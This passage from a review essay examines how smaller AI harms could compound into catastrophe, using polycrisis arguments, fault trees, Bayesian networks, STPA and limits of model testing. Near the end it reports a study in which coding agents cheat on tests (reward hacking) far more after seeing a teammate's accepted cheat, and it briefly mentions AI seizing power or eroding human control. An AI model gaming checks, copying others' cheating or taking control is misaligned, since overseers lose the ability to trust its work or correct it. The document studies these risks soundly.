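5. A triggering event then causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of smaller AI harms to climate change, where each emission seems minor but together they can change the climate irreversibly. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction between decisive and accumulative risks to argue that models of AI risk should include more ways for an existential threat to arise.

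To illustrate the hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which faked media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust in institutions, and automated trading has made markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communications fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

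The story doesn't show how much the earlier erosion matters, because an attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster for any society. A more informative test would be to imagine the same attack on a society with trusted institutions and stable markets, and ask which later steps would still happen. The story also depends on a deliberate attack, so it is partly about misuse. The hypothesis allows for a milder trigger, such as a flood or a bank failure, but the erosion would then have to be much more severe for the society to collapse.

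### The polycrisis argument

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that interact to do more harm than the total they would do separately. Bales divides the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe in this way into three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms will do much more damage together than the total they would do separately. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined damage will be enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

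Bales supports INTERACTION mainly by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens the state. Responding to one harm uses up money and staff. At its peaks, for example, Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. A long series of disasters can exhaust people's willingness to respond, which researchers call *disaster fatigue*. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. Rich people can protect themselves, for example by using a private hospital when the public one shuts down, so they may have the least reason to fix a problem even though they have the most power to do so.

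Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. Competing groups could hand so many decisions to AI that nobody controls the result, much as in gradual disempowerment. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak and divided to stop them.

These all differ from the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, and the difference makes it easier for Bales to explain why the damage would last. A dictatorship has people who work to keep it in place, whereas the survivors of a collapse have strong reasons to rebuild.

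Bales concludes only that the model is "sufficiently plausible to call for further evaluation", not that a catastrophic polycrisis is inevitable or even more likely than not. Bales adds that the paper does not establish that anyone needs to reduce the risk. Bales compares this approach to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without having to prove that it will.

Bales also deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, setting aside ways that harm might be avoided. For example, AI might help defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers, or a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. This focus is reasonable when exploring a threat, but it leaves the paper with little guidance on how likely the threat is.

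### How two survivable shocks can become a disaster

Suppose a country has an emergency reserve of £10 billion, which refills at £1 billion a month after use. A cyberattack does £7 billion of damage and a flood does £6 billion. The reserve can cover repairs from either one. Each £1 billion of repairs that the country can't pay for at once causes a further £4 billion in losses, because hospitals stay shut and companies go bankrupt.

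| When the flood comes | Reserve left for the flood | Delayed repairs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year after the attack | £10 billion | None | £13 billion |
| Three months after | £6 billion | None | £13 billion |
| One month after | £4 billion | £2 billion | £21 billion |
| The same week | £3 billion | £3 billion | £25 billion |

The flood is equally severe every time, but the total cost nearly doubles if the flood comes before the reserve has started to refill. The effect disappears if the two shocks are at least three months apart.

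The same arithmetic shows how erosion could go unnoticed. Suppose an attack costing £7 billion comes every six months. The reserve starts at £10 billion and regains only £6 billion between attacks, so it holds £9 billion before the second attack, £8 billion before the third, £7 billion before the fourth and £6 billion before the fifth. The country repairs the damage from the first four attacks in full, and anyone who looked only at the damage would see four recoveries. The fifth attack leaves £1 billion of repairs that the country can't afford. If the attacks came every seven months instead, the reserve would refill completely each time and the losses wouldn't accumulate.

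Kasirzadeh's fourth premise therefore depends on whether shocks use up society's reserves faster than people can rebuild them. These reserves include money, spare stocks of a drug, clerks who can still do the work by hand, and the public's willingness to follow emergency instructions. A country can replace drug stocks in weeks, but training staff or regaining trust may take years.

In this example, the country has a bad year after the fifth attack, but the reserve refills if the attacks stop. To cause a lasting collapse, the delayed repairs would also have to slow the refilling, for example by bankrupting so many companies that the government could no longer collect enough tax.

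### When harms together are no worse than the sum

Compound harm does not always exceed the sum of its parts. In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish *propagation*, where one failure contributes to another, as in a cascade, from common causes. Both can make services fail together, but they affect the average loss differently.

If L₁ and L₂ are the losses in two services over the same period, and nobody counts any damage twice, then

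E(L₁ + L₂) = E(L₁) + E(L₂)

where E means the expected, or average, value. The equation holds whether or not the two losses are independent. For example, suppose a power grid and a payment system each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year, and each failure costs £5 billion.

| How the failures are related | Chance that both fail in a year | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | £1 billion |
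| A common cause always disables both | 10% | £1 billion |
| A grid failure raises the payment system's chance of failing to 50% | 5% | £1.2 billion |

The common cause makes a double failure ten times as likely but leaves the average loss unchanged, because years with no failure also become more common. Propagation raises the average loss because the payment system now fails in 14 per cent of years instead of 10. The equation still holds once the payment system's higher expected loss is included. This is why Sienicki and Sienicki warn against measuring each risk in isolation and then adding up the results.

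Two harms can also cost less when they happen together than when they happen separately. If a power cut has already closed a shop, the shop loses little more when card payments fail too. If a double failure cost £7 billion instead of £10 billion, the average loss under the common cause would fall to £0.7 billion a year.

These distinctions matter because the risk of catastrophe depends more on the chance of an extremely bad year than on how bad an average year is. AI could make such a year more likely through common causes alone, even if Bales's INTERACTION claim were false. Two harms can also make each other worse and still total far less than a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that feedback between failures can stay within limits or even dampen the disruption, so a loop in a causal diagram is not evidence of a runaway collapse.

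### Do societies recover and learn?

Societies have survived compound crises before. The financial crisis of 2008 spread from American mortgages to banks and governments around the world. The COVID-19 pandemic combined mass illness with closed schools, broken supply chains and false information about vaccines. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Yet world output, which fell by roughly 3 per cent in 2020, rose above its 2019 level in 2021.

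Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past collapses of civilisations did not end humanity or make recovery impossible. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and that the pandemic showed how quickly a regional crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread, but also evidence against permanent collapse, since the world recovered. Connections between countries also helped the recovery, because those that couldn't develop a vaccine could import one.

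The two crises also show how hard it is to say whether resilience is rising or falling. After 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital, and banks kept lending when the pandemic struck. But the US government had less room to borrow, because federal debt held by the public had grown from about 35 per cent of GDP in 2007 to about 79 per cent in 2019. It reached about 100 per cent in 2020. The government could still borrow cheaply that year, so it was evidently not close to its limit.

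Past survival is weak evidence about the worst cases. If every global crisis had a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation, humanity would survive five in a row 77 per cent of the time. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly conclude that past disasters show neither that humanity will always recover nor that a future loss must be permanent.

Learning could stop harms from accumulating. In the example with an attack every six months, the reserve would never run out if the country learned enough from each attack to make the next one 10 per cent less costly. The reserve would be lowest after the second attack, at £2.7 billion.

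People can't learn from a failure they don't notice. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on financial services, argues that rules designed for outages will miss many AI failures because a service can be "continuously available and continuously wrong". If a bank's AI slightly misjudged loans for two years, for example, there would be no outage to prompt an investigation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a related argument that harm from everyday AI use may build up through repetition without any single event clearly breaking a rule. Both papers describe plausible gaps in monitoring, but neither shows that large losses are already building up in those gaps.

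AI could also reduce the variety of methods that people can fall back on. A food and water expert told Schön and colleagues that relying too much on any one technique reduces resilience, which depends on having different crops and tools. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the evidence on algorithmic monoculture and lost manual skills.

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the hypothesis allows for temporary recoveries, but the 2040 story includes none, so the objection applies more to the story than to the hypothesis. Past resistance to new technology has had mixed results. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 with little lasting effect, while American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the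 use of AI.

Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places. The European Union's worker protections and social security might help it absorb job losses that would cause more trouble in the United States. If so, regions would not all run out of reserves at the same time, and the stronger ones could help the others recover. These regional differences would help much less in a war between major powers, which could quickly draw in regions that had been coping well.

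### Slow change and resilience

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor respond directly to Kasirzadeh in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, through gradual *diffusion*, or spread into everyday use. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan estimated that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades".

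Narayanan and Kapoor share much of Kasirzadeh's concern about slow, systemic harms, including inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also point out that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, whereas their own concern is people and companies using AI to advance their interests in ordinary ways.

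They mainly recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. Examples include supporting the free press, building early-warning systems and requiring companies to report AI failures. They argue that these measures would help however AI turns out. They also favour more competition and openly released models, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

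In the reserve example, slower diffusion would leave more time between shocks, and resilience measures would enlarge the reserve or refill it faster. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about both, Kasirzadeh's fourth premise is probably false.

Critics mostly attack the claim about speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the pair's theses, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies.

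The surge in security patches in 2026 suggests that the speed of AI adoption varies by field. Attackers did not need approval from a regulator or a hospital board to use AI tools. Slow adoption in medicine or law would do little to protect a hospital from hackers who adopt AI quickly.

Resilience also costs money, so it is a good answer to the accumulative hypothesis only where someone pays for it. The organisations that would have to pay often have reasons not to. The hospitals that cut their drug stocks and the pension office that let its manual skills disappear both saved money by using up a reserve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

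Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Stephen Downes, a researcher on online learning who disagrees with much of the essay, summarises it as a case for many small interventions over one big one. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that extraordinary measures tend to restrict activity because of expected harms rather than ones that have occurred.

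Supporters of the accumulative hypothesis would answer that waiting for proof is dangerous if a society can pass the point of no return before the harm is obvious. But the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction, since nobody has shown where that point is. Some measures avoid this dispute. For example, requiring hospitals to keep a week's supply of essential drugs would not restrict anyone's use of AI, and would be useful even if the hypothesis were wrong.

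### What would count against accumulation

The accumulative hypothesis risks fitting any outcome. If nothing goes wrong for ten years, its supporters can say that resilience is eroding unseen. If a crisis comes and society recovers, they can say the recovery is temporary within a longer decline. Kasirzadeh gives no dates, does not estimate the critical threshold, and leaves open which warning signs would show that a society is approaching it. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that the model is too complex to be useful by saying that the complexity is realistic and calling for better monitoring and simulations. But monitoring can test the hypothesis only if its supporters say beforehand what they expect to find.

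Researchers could start by measuring recovery times. Ecologists have found that some ecosystems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach collapse, and a society that is losing resilience might do the same. If outages of similar size take no longer to repair in 2036 than in 2026, though far more services depend on AI, that would be evidence against a loss of resilience in those services. Researchers should also measure reserves, such as days of stock and the number of staff who can work without AI, because recovery can look normal until a reserve is nearly empty.

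Storms would allow a fairer comparison, because they strike regardless of how much AI a place uses. Researchers could compare how long hospitals that adopted AI early take to recover from a storm with how long similar hospitals that adopted it late take. If the early adopters recover just as quickly, AI has probably not made them less resilient to storms. A similar comparison could test Bales's INTERACTION claim. If a cyberattack on a hospital does no more damage during a severe flu season than in a quiet month, those two harms do not make each other worse.

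A supporter could still reply that the erosion is happening somewhere else, unless they had named in advance which services and reserves would decline, by how much, and by when.

None of these measurements could show whether a collapse would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who argues that smaller harms from AI could add up to a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent the survivors from rebuilding. A lasting dictatorship or a war that killed almost everyone could prevent it, but they would then need evidence that the smaller harms make either substantially more likely.

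## Mapping possible chains before they happen

An argument that small harms could grow into a catastrophe is easier to check if someone writes out every link in the chain. An investigator can trace the links behind an outage through change logs and test records, but those records don't exist before the event, so an analyst has to map what could happen.

Engineers have long drawn such maps for nuclear power stations. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller events, estimated the chance of each and combined the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that this works well where engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but nobody has such a list for general-purpose AI.

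### One payments failure, drawn four ways

Suppose most banks in a country use the same AI model to screen payments for fraud. The model holds any payment it flags as suspicious until a human reviewer has checked it.

1. The supplier updates the model at every bank on the same night. The new version catches more fraud, as intended, but holds 3 per cent of payments instead of 1.
2. The reviewers fall behind. Customers try to pay again, the model treats repeated payments as suspicious, as its specification requires, and it is soon holding most payments.
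3. The banks try to go back to the old version but can't.
4. They have too few staff to approve payments by hand, so most payments fail for more than a week.

The model passed each bank's tests, which used records of past payments from weeks when nobody was trying to pay three times.

To build a *fault tree*, an analyst starts with the harm and works backwards to the events that could produce it. An *AND gate* joins events that must all happen, and an *OR gate* joins events of which any one is enough. Here is a tree for the payments failure, with invented probabilities for a single year:

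- Most payments fail for more than a week if all of these happen (AND):
  - the update swamps the reviewers (0.1)
  - the banks can't go back to the old version, for either of two reasons (OR):
    - the supplier has deleted it (0.2)
    - it can't read the new payment records (0.1)
  - the banks have too few staff to approve payments by hand (0.5)

If the events are independent, the OR gate gives 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28, and the AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.014, or 1.4 per cent a year.

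A *minimal cut set* is a set of events that together would cause the harm, but wouldn't if any one of them were missing. This tree has two, one for each reason the banks can't go back. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends using these sets to decide what to quantify and fix first. Having enough trained staff would break both sets, whereas a rule against deleting the old version would break only one.

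A fault tree can't show feedback, because no event in it can be among its own causes. The customers' repeated attempts cause the payment system to become blocked on a busy morning, but the tree doesn't show them separately from the entry for overloaded reviewers.

An *event tree* traces what could follow from one event, here the reviewers being swamped, and branches at each point where a safeguard either works or fails.

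| What happens next | Outcome | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The banks go back to the old version | Payments are a day late | 7.2% |
| They can't, but staff approve enough payments by hand | Payments are slow for weeks | 1.4% |
| They can't, and there are too few staff | Most payments fail for more than a week | 1.4% |

The event tree includes the milder outcomes that the fault tree leaves out, but it can't show feedback either, because its branches never lead back to an earlier point. The analyst could add a new set of branches for each day of the crisis, but the tree would grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no questions already give 1,024 endings.

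A *causal loop diagram* is designed to show feedback. The analyst draws an arrow from one quantity to another and marks whether an increase in the first raises or lowers the second. For example, more held payments lead to more repeated attempts, which lead to more held payments. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) calls this a *reinforcing loop*. A *balancing loop* works against a change. One would form here if customers who saw long delays switched to cash, leaving the banks with fewer payments to check.

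Such loops also occur in AI development. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a language model whose customers use it to write articles, which the developer then collects as training data for the next version.

A causal loop diagram doesn't show how strong a loop is. If every 100 held payments lead to 50 more, an initial 100 grow until the total levels off at 200. If every 100 lead to 100 or more, the total keeps growing until the model is holding almost every payment. The diagram is the same in both cases, so an analyst has to put numbers on the arrows and run a simulation to tell them apart.

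In a *Bayesian network*, each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. This lets the analyst drop the assumption that events are independent. Suppose the banks are cutting costs in half of all years, and that this affects two of the events in the fault tree:

| | Years of cost-cutting | Other years |
|---|---|---|
| The update swamps the reviewers | 18% | 2% |
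| Too few staff to approve payments by hand | 90% | 10% |

The averages are still 10 and 50 per cent, as in the fault tree, but the two problems now tend to occur together, which raises the chance of a long failure from 1.4 to 2.3 per cent. The network can also be used to update the estimates once trouble has started. Swamped reviewers are a sign that the banks have been cutting costs, so the chance that the banks also lack staff for manual work rises from 50 to 82 per cent.

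Standard Bayesian networks don't allow loops, as Jackson and colleagues note. An analyst can represent a loop by including a separate copy of each event for every day, so that Monday's held payments affect Tuesday's repeated attempts, which affect Wednesday's held payments. But every copy needs its own table of probabilities, and the number of rows doubles with each yes-or-no cause. An event with ten such causes needs a table with 1,024 rows.

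### When every part works and the system fails

*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding hazards without first looking for a broken part. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA deals with unsafe interactions between components that each function correctly. The analyst treats safety as a matter of control, asking who can give which orders and what they know when they give them. For the payments failure, STPA's four steps might go as follows.

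1. *Name the losses and hazards.* The loss is that people can't buy food or medicine. The hazard, a state of the system that could lead to this loss, is that the banks are holding payments faster than they can release them.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The supplier chooses which version of the model runs. A manager at each bank can suspend it. A regulator supervises the banks.
3. *List the unsafe control actions.* The manager might fail to suspend the model when necessary, suspend it unnecessarily, do so too late, or restart it too soon.
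4. *Explain how each could happen.* The manager sees only one bank's queue and takes it for a busy morning. The supplier is watching the fraud figures, which are falling as promised. The regulator gets a report from the banks once a week.

Everyone does the job they were given, but by the time anyone sees the whole problem, the queue is too long to clear. A shared count of held payments, updated every hour, might have helped, though a better model wouldn't have made much difference.

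STPA handles feedback better than the two kinds of tree because its diagrams show loops of orders and information. However, the customers' repeated attempts will appear only if the analyst thinks to include them. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can't show which of a hundred unsafe actions deserves attention first.

There is some evidence that the method finds real problems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months applying it to the reliability of the company's services. According to Google, doing the same analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made that judgement in hindsight, when it is easier to see which flaws mattered. Mylius applied STPA to an AI company's own safeguards and concluded that it can identify causes that less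 structured methods may miss.

The other main 2025 application, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), provides a table of prompts to help safety staff think of ways people might lose control of an AI system. Its worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. But the paper leaves interactions between separate systems containing AI out of scope and doesn't fully address systems in which nobody is in overall control, and the payments failure has both features.

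In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how a system can decay while every part works. They studied a generic AI company whose programmers use a coding agent, and combined STPA with two related methods. One of these, the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, is used to find harm that arises from ordinary variation in how people and machines do their work. They suggested that a company's safeguards could all weaken together. Staff grant more exceptions to the rules, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster. They also identified a danger in upgrades, since a new model can behave differently overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. The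 banks have the same problem, because their team of reviewers is sized for the previous version.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about how companies say they operate, so their findings are possibilities rather than observations. They acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They declined to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because a ranking made without data from inside a company would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding".

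### Methods designed for AI

Analysts have recently adapted these techniques to AI. So far, the methods that cover chains in which no model misbehaves give rough numbers or none, while the detailed numerical work is mostly about misuse.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Ze Shen Chin, 2025) maps six routes to catastrophe step by step. Three of them don't require a model to misbehave: people gradually losing control as AI takes over their work, environmental damage from data centres, and a race between countries that ends in war. Chin observes that AI which is good at many tasks is a largely desirable starting point, so preventing the gradual loss of control mostly means acting later in the chain. The map of the race to war is much less specific, listing the triggering event as "any event". That may well be realistic, but it gives an analyst little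 to watch for. Chin offers one scenario for each risk and no probabilities.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a workbook that guides an assessor through a wide range of hazards and ends in a report card. The assessor works forwards from what the AI can do and backwards from harms to society. The paper explicitly includes harm from AI that succeeds at something people don't want, and it lists ways harm can spread, such as accumulation and correlation. The assessor chooses from broad probability bands instead of giving exact probabilities, which suits events that have never happened.

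This method comes closest to covering the payments failure, but its suggested formula for likelihood assumes misuse. Touzet and colleagues report that the formula multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that harm follows. Nobody misuses anything in the payments failure, so an assessor would have to replace the middle term.

The most detailed numerical method comes from the research organisation SaferAI, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to finish, and how much damage it would do. They first estimate these figures for the case where no AI is used, then ask experts how much an AI model of a given ability would change them. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity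 Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks, which it models as Bayesian networks. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Jackson and colleagues likewise limit their workshop report to misuse and some kinds of loss of control.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether their expert review could catch bad numbers. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with decades of records. An expert would find it much harder to spot a false probability for a national payments failure that has never happened.

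*R-BED* (2026) gives a formula for the expected loss from a chain that passes through a failure:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity, given both

The formula covers the payments failure only if the swamped reviewers count as a failure. If only the model's errors count, the first term is zero and so is the expected loss. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a *risk budget*, a limit on how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute. It treats risk as depending on both the model and the conditions in which people use it. But the risk of the payments failure would be hard to divide in this way, because neither the update nor the shortage of reviewers would have caused harm alone.

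### Four links and fifty chains

Suppose a chain has four links, each with a 0.3 chance of happening in a given year. If the links are independent, the chance that all four happen is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

or about 0.8 per cent, which looks negligible. But if there are 50 such chains, all independent of each other, the chance that at least one is completed is

1 − (1 − 0.0081)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33

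So someone who examined each chain separately could dismiss all 50 and still face a one-in-three chance that one of them would happen that year.

Both figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose that one year in four is a strained year, with tight budgets and rushed updates, in which each link has a 0.9 chance of happening. In other years the chance is 0.1. Each link still has an average chance of 0.3, but the chance of completing the chain is now

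(0.25 × 0.9⁴) + (0.75 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 0.164

or 16.4 per cent, about twenty times as high. The effect on the 50 chains depends on whether they are all strained in the same years.

| Links within each chain | The 50 chains | Chance that a given chain is completed | Chance that at least one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 0.8% | 33% |
| Independent | All completed together or not at all | 0.8% | 0.8% |
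| More likely in strained years | Each has its own strained years | 16.4% | Over 99.9% |
| More likely in strained years | All have the same strained years | 16.4% | 25% |

Dependence between links makes each chain more likely to be completed here, but if the chains also depend on each other, the chance that at least one is completed falls. In the bottom row, however, about 33 of the 50 chains would be completed at once in a strained year, which would be far more dangerous than the occasional single failure in the top row. A shared cause matters most in the worst years, as in the beta-factor calculation for backups.

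Dependence between links can also protect people, and a balancing loop can matter as much as a shared weakness. For example, if the first link alarms people so much that each later link has only a 0.1 chance of happening, the chance of completing the chain falls to 0.03 per cent.

An analyst can avoid part of the problem by estimating how likely each link is *if the earlier ones have already happened*, as *R-BED* requires. Multiplying these probabilities is correct whether or not the links are independent. Touzet and colleagues also suggest copulas, functions that describe how strongly several quantities vary together without specifying the cause. The analyst still has to estimate how strong the dependence is, and the number of pairs that might be related rises from ten in a model with five uncertain quantities to 45 in a model with ten. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models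 assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified.

### Missing chains, invented numbers and good stories

No list of chains is complete, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk. That is true if the listed chains have accurate probabilities, but analysts can also overcount. If they list ten slightly different versions of the payments failure and treat them as independent, their estimate of the total risk rises even though the actual risk is the same.

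Murray and colleagues note that dividing a chain into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows more clearly where to act. But each extra step also commits the analyst to a particular route and leaves out others that an expert might have considered when judging the chain as a whole. If banks might lose the old version in five different ways and the map includes only two, the calculated probability will be too low.

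The probabilities are often little more than guesses, and multiplying them magnifies the errors. If each link in the example had a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the chance that at least one of 50 independent chains is completed would be 8 per cent. If it were 0.4, the chance would be 73 per cent. Few experts could say with confidence whether 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 is right for an event that has never happened. Murray and colleagues ask for a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess, and carry the range through to the final result. This shows how uncertain the experts are, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

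Details can also make an unlikely story convincing. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure. But two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. A map of an AI catastrophe supplies a reason for every step, so its readers may make the same mistake. One precaution is to write an equally detailed story that begins with the same update but ends harmlessly, and to estimate the chance of each.

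The final figure is also very hard to check. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. As Jackson and colleagues describe the dilemma, nobody can show that a risk model is valid without the outcomes it is meant to help prevent.

### Looking for weak links

These problems are much less serious if the aim is to find weak links rather than forecast a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can produce very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safeguard as most helpful, and that this agreement may matter more than the accuracy of either estimate.

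In the payments failure, for example, the banks could make the supplier keep the old version of the model, or train enough staff to halve the chance of a shortage.

| | Fault tree | Bayesian network with cost-cutting |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Supplier keeps the old version | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Banks halve the chance of a staff shortage | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The two methods give different estimates of the risk, but keeping the old version helps more under both. The ranking would also stay the same if the estimated chance that an update overwhelms the reviewers were very wrong, because that chance affects both options equally.

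Some errors in these estimates would change which measure is best. The calculations assume that the old version is more likely to be missing (0.2) than unable to read the new records (0.1). If the true figures were 0.05 and 0.25, keeping the old version would hardly help, and training staff would be the better choice. The map therefore shows the banks which estimates to check. They can do this without anyone having to imagine a catastrophe, by asking the supplier whether it still has the old version, then loading that version on a test machine and giving it a day's worth of new payment records.

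A ranking like this still favours safeguards against the chains on the list. Trained staff would also be useful in a power cut, a cyberattack or a failure nobody has thought of, while an old copy of one model would not. If the two options cost about the same and the calculated difference is small, this wider usefulness is a good reason to choose the staff.

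## What tests of a single model miss

The banks in the payments failure tested their fraud model before using it, and it passed. This was a *model-level evaluation*, a test of one AI model or product on its own. There are three main reasons to think such tests can't find indirect chains.

- *The test holds the surroundings fixed.* The banks used records of past payments, so no customer could react to a held payment by trying again.
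- *The harm depends on how many others use the model.* If one bank holds most payments for a week, its customers can open an account elsewhere. If every bank does, people can't buy food.
- *The effects come later than the test.* A test takes hours or weeks, but the pension office lost its manual skills over ten years.

These reasons describe most current tests accurately, but a developer can get around each of them to some extent.

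### What a developer can measure anyway

A tester can simulate how a model's surroundings react to it. The banks could have connected one copy of the fraud model to a simple program that simulated customers resubmitting some of the held payments. They would then have seen the queue grow on a single computer. But somebody would have had to anticipate that customers would resubmit payments and guess how often they would do it.

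A tester can also often predict what many copies of a model will do by testing one, because copies respond to the same input with the same probabilities. If a model rejects a certain loan application every time, fifty banks that use it will all reject that application. The test doesn't show how many banks will buy the model, but the developer's sales records will.

The delay is the hardest problem to avoid. No test of the pension software could have shown that the office would stop training clerks, because that was the managers' decision. By the time the loss of skill mattered, the office might also have replaced the model several times.

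Testers can still look for tendencies that make later links in the chain more likely. They can compare models' errors to measure how uniform their answers are. They can also check whether a model encourages people to rely on it, and Sharma and colleagues looked for this in conversations with Claude. Finally, they can check whether a model ignores side effects, as a simulated assistant did when it helped its user and left a bystander with less control.

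*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market of AI buyers and sellers in which buyers based on every model tested tended to accept the first offer they received. A developer could find this tendency in one model by changing the order of the offers. But if most buyers used such models, sellers might gain more by answering quickly than by improving what they sell.

These tendencies matter, but they aren't harms in themselves. Uniform answers do little damage if only one bank in fifty uses the model. To predict harm from a tendency, someone has to work out what a whole group will do, which can be very different from what its members do alone.

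### Groups that don't resemble their members

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), AI agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each choose one of two words. Both gain points if their words match and lose points if they don't. The agents remember their last few rounds, and nobody asks the group as a whole to agree.

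Most groups eventually agreed on a word, but often not the one the agents favoured at the start. Four models had nearly the same initial tendency when choosing between "her" and "his". In groups of 24 agents, two of the models settled on "her" and two on "his". Llama 3.1 was initially more likely to choose "straight" than "gay", but its groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

A test of each model's first choice would miss this because the outcome also depends on how agents react to earlier rounds. For example, a model with no initial preference might still switch away from one word more often than the other after a failed match.

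Flint and colleagues found this by asking each model for its probability of choosing each word after every possible set of remembered rounds. They then used those probabilities, rather than live agents, to simulate groups of up to about 10,000. Tests of a single model could therefore have revealed the result, but only if they covered every possible memory and were followed by a simulation of the game. The models are now old, and the game is very simple. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the majority influenced agents about as strongly, or slightly more strongly, in larger groups.

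### How cheating spreads between agents

The largest study of this question is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). *Reward hacking* means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The paper reports 17 experiments, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. About 16,000 of the agents used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

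Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to get past a test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' work. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
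|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, after a teammate's cheat appeared as "accepted" | 94% |
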